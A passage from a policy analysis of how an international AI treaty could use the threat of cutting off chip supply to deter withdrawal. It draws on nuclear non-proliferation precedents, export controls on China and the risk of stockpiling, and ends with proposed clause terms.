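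The nuclear rules have the same gap. Section 128 and the suppliers' full-scope safeguards condition apply only to non-nuclear-weapon states, so neither would affect the United States or Russia if it left the NPT. The gap matters less for the NPT, because its main purpose is to stop more states from getting the bomb. A treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted would have to restrain the two countries leading in AI.

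Even the United States needs Taiwanese factories, Dutch machines and South Korean memory to make its best chips, and those three governments could in principle withhold them. But the United States would be much better placed to punish these suppliers than they would be to punish it. Taiwan and South Korea rely on it for their defence, and American export law also covers many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule kept the worldwide reach of that provision.

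A better reply is that the threat of a resumed race might keep the leading states in the treaty. If the United States left, China would presumably stop restraining its own AI developers, and American officials would know that in advance. How well this threat works depends on how each government rates its chances of winning. The objection therefore succeeds against a supply penalty, but it doesn't rule out other ways of keeping the leading states in.

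### A cut-off speeds up home production

Export controls give a state a reason to build what it can no longer buy. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* finds that the controls "have clearly accelerated" China's push for self-reliance. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the company's share of China's advanced AI chip market at about 95 per cent before the controls, according to *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), an Associated Press report. An analyst quoted by Kok and colleagues put it at 55 per cent in 2025. Huawei expects its AI processor revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*.

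China has even turned down chips it could have had. In early November 2026, Reuters reported that the Chinese government was withholding approval for about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips to enter from Hong Kong. This counts against the case for the threat, which assumes that states want the chips badly enough to accept conditions. A government that fears a future cut-off may accept slower progress now to be less exposed later.

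But China is still far from replacing what it has lost. SMIC is running at 98 per cent of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips. In July the government decided to let companies buy some H200s to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck", according to *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026). It probably would not have done so if Chinese factories could have met the demand.

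Most other states could not follow China, because they have no advanced chip industry to expand. A treaty might also lead to less domestic chip production than the present controls do, since members could keep their supply by following the rules. The nuclear record offers some support for this, though only by analogy. South Korea has bought foreign reactor fuel for decades and still has no commercial enrichment plant, partly because the United States has opposed one.

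### A state could stock up and then leave

A treaty that rewards members with chips may equip a state that later withdraws. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that states expecting a worldwide ban on advanced AI might stockpile computing in advance, and that once AI hardware has spread widely, the spread may be "effectively irreversible". The other members might not know how much computing a withdrawing state had. Border detectors can pick up nuclear material because it is radioactive, but AI chips give off no such signal, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out.

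The problem gets worse with time. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. At the lowest rate, if 9 per cent of a departed state's chips failed each year, the chips still working after three years could do about 20 times as much useful training as the whole stock could on the day the state left (0.91³ × 3³ ≈ 20). This assumes that the state can copy or rediscover the improvements.

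The same state would keep falling further behind the leaders as they added new chips. A cut-off therefore works well if the other members mainly want to stay ahead of the state that leaves. It works badly if they fear a fixed level of capability, such as an AI system that could help design a biological weapon, because the state may eventually reach that level with the chips it already has. Stopping it from using a finished model would be harder still, because, as Barnett notes, a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

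Suppliers can reduce this risk by keeping the chips outside the buyer's territory. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that each Chinese company had to keep most of its H200 allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warns that the American licence terms are difficult to audit and enforce once the chips are in China.

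Russia limits the same risk at Bushehr by requiring Iran to return its spent fuel. For AI, the equivalent would be giving members computing time in data centres that other members host. This answers the objection fairly well for computing, but a government whose hospitals, banks and armed forces ran on chips abroad would give up a good deal of independence, and might prefer not to join.

### Suppliers have reasons to make exceptions

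A supplier loses money and influence when it refuses a sale. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described this problem while the Trump administration was replacing the worldwide rule on AI chip exports. It argued that American companies would lose major foreign markets if the United States controlled exports too tightly, but that removing most controls outside China would let large-scale smuggling continue and a core technology move abroad. Carnegie also thought the United States could use chips as leverage in deals with "geopolitical swing states", which is a reason to treat some buyers more leniently than a uniform rule would.

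American policy has since moved in both directions. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls recent policy inconsistent and argues that controls on AI work only as long as Washington or Beijing is willing to maintain them. For a treaty member, each exception for a state that had left would lower p, the chance of punishment for leaving, and each sudden restriction on a state that had followed the rules would raise q, and both changes make leaving more attractive.

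Belfield argues that governments that regulate their own AI companies would not want to export chips to a "compute haven", a state that attracts developers with weaker rules, because it would undercut them and might build something dangerous. That seems right when the suppliers distrust the state leaving the treaty, but it is less convincing when that state is a useful partner. The United States pressed for India's nuclear exemption largely because it wanted a closer strategic relationship. This suggests that it would have similar reasons to excuse a friendly state that left an AI treaty.

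The wording of a treaty can't remove these motives, but it can make an exception more visible and harder for one government to grant alone. It can also require the favoured state to give something in return, such as continued inspections.

### Would buyers see a cartel?

States that need chips may object to a treaty run by the states that sell them. Belfield accepts that critics could attack his scheme, as they attack the NPT, for unfairly dividing states that are allowed a dangerous capability from states that are not. He thinks large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could resent it. Chinese commentators already describe the existing controls in these terms. In *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), experts told the state-run Global Times that American officials were stretching the meaning of national security.

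Governments friendly to the United States have doubts as well. Chatham House advises them to be careful about relying on AI systems they don't control, and links the growth of "sovereign AI" projects to American unpredictability. A state that has just spent heavily to reduce its dependence on foreign chips is unlikely to sign a treaty that uses this dependence to keep it from withdrawing.

Belfield replies that the United States already restricts chip sales around the world, and that his agreement would at least give excluded states a way to get chips by meeting known conditions. This should appeal to a state that can't buy chips now, but much less to one that already buys what it wants, since membership would only add inspections. Another benefit, according to the website If Anyone Builds It, which hosts a draft treaty, is that members could own and make chips under monitoring without other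 states treating this as a threat. But that is attractive mainly because the draft lets members act against outsiders, which won't do much to calm fears of a cartel.

The better answer is to give buyers a firm promise of supply. An AI treaty could go further than Article IV of the NPT and guarantee, for example, a minimum amount of computing that a compliant member may always buy. The promise would make joining more worthwhile and, by lowering q, make the threat of losing supply more effective.

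### Three kinds of leaver

A customer state has the most to lose from a cut-off. Suppose it rents 60 per cent of its computing abroad and owns the rest. When it leaves the treaty, it loses the rented part within a day. If its own chips fail at 9 per cent a year while computing elsewhere grows 2.6-fold, after a year its computing relative to the leaders' is 14 per cent of what it was. It could still run open-weight models for ordinary purposes, so daily life would go on much as before. But it would have too few chips to compete in advanced AI, which removes one of the main reasons to leave. The studies of nuclear deterrence also found that pressure works best on dependent states. The threat would be weaker against a customer that has already imported a large stock of chips or found a supplier outside the treaty.

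A state with some production of its own is harder to hold, and how much harder depends on what it makes. China makes whole accelerators, so it could limit its losses but not avoid them. A cut-off would hurt some of its companies more than others. An analyst quoted by Kok and colleagues expects the largest, such as Alibaba and Tencent, to cope best because they invested early in data centres at home. Start-ups such as Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, might have to rent computing power from their rivals. Cutting off China could therefore also slow the development of open-weight models that other departing states would rely on.

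South Korea is different because it makes high-bandwidth memory, which all the other members need to produce their own chips. If it left and they refused to sell it accelerators, it could refuse to sell them memory. The Netherlands could do the same with lithography machines. Nuclear suppliers have rarely faced a customer that could retaliate this way. The threat of retaliation might discourage both sides from a break, but it would also tempt the other members to waive the penalty.

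If a main supplier left the treaty, the penalty would weaken for everyone else. If the United States left, the remaining members would lose their largest source of chips despite having complied. They might regain it by leaving too, since the United States might welcome them as customers. If China left, the American-led suppliers could still cut off other states that withdrew, but those states could turn to China, though its stocks are limited for now. The treaty would need other ways to keep the United States and China in, such as the mutual shut-off switches that Scher and colleagues suggest.

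### What a supply clause would have to settle

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests penalties for an AI treaty that include trade restrictions and revoking chips' digital licences. It describes NPT enforcement as collective, with no state acting alone. In practice, supplier governments have mostly decided for themselves when to stop supply, and the United States acted first at Tarapur. An AI clause would therefore have to specify who must do what. The following terms would suit customers and states with some production.

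1. *The trigger.* Supply stops when inspectors can no longer check how a state uses its AI chips, whether it has left lawfully, broken the treaty or shut them out. Section 128 of the US Atomic Energy Act works this way for nuclear exports, and it avoids an argument about fault. For chip-making machines, leaving is enough by itself, as it is for enrichment plants under the nuclear suppliers' 2011 criteria.

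2. *Who decides.* The inspectors report that they have lost access, and each supplier's licensing office must then refuse exports, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission must. If members accuse a state of a breach that it denies, a council decides by majority and the accused state has no vote. The IAEA's board could report Iran to the Security Council in September 2026 because no member had a veto. Scher and colleagues would give an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, but their council needs consensus to act.

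3. *What stops at once.* Deliveries of chips and machines stop on the day a state gives notice, as the United States proposed in 2005 for nuclear exports to states seeking weapons. Otherwise the state could use the notice period to fill its warehouses. Rented computing and online models can continue until the exit takes effect, because they leave nothing behind. Security updates for hospitals and power grids continue even after that, much as the nuclear suppliers allow exports essential to the safety of existing plants.

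4. *Which duties survive.* The state keeps its supplied chips under inspection, doesn't use them for banned training and doesn't resell them. Section 123 agreements likewise require safeguards to outlast the agreement itself. To make the promise usable, each member signs a separate inspection agreement when it joins, which lies dormant until it leaves, as Goldschmidt proposed for nuclear plants.

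5. *Waivers.* No supplier may grant one alone. The supplier states can agree to one together, for a year at a time, and only if inspections continue. India's exemption from the nuclear suppliers' rule needed the consent of every member, but it had no expiry date, so nobody ever had to defend renewing it.

6. *Compensation.* If suppliers want chips back, they pay a price that falls each year on a schedule fixed at the time of sale. The US-India agreement left the amount to negotiation, which gave India a way to delay any return. A state that keeps its chips under inspection receives nothing, since it still has the use of them.

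7. *The way back in.* A state that readmits inspectors can buy again in stages, once it has accounted for what it did while outside. The consortium building North Korea's reactors planned to withhold the main nuclear components until the IAEA was satisfied about the country's past plutonium production.

If deliveries stop when a state gives notice, the length of the notice period also matters. Finke recommends four months, partly because the fastest construction of a leading data centre took about that long, and members might need to respond quickly to a rival outside the treaty. Scher and colleagues require twelve months. With the same failure and growth rates as before, a state with no chip production of its own would leave with about 70 per cent of its relative position in computing after four months' notice, and about 35 per cent after twelve. A long notice period therefore imposes much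 of the penalty while the state is still under inspection and can change its mind. But it would also hold back a member with a genuine reason to leave, which might break the treaty instead.

A state's return to an AI treaty would be harder to verify than North Korea's planned return to the NPT. Inspectors can count chips and examine data centres, but a state that trained a dangerous model while outside the treaty could keep a hidden copy on a disk. Barnett thinks that even if the state had deleted every copy, other states might have no way to verify this. They would then have to monitor any chips on which the returning state could run the model, including groups of chips too small for the treaty to have covered before.
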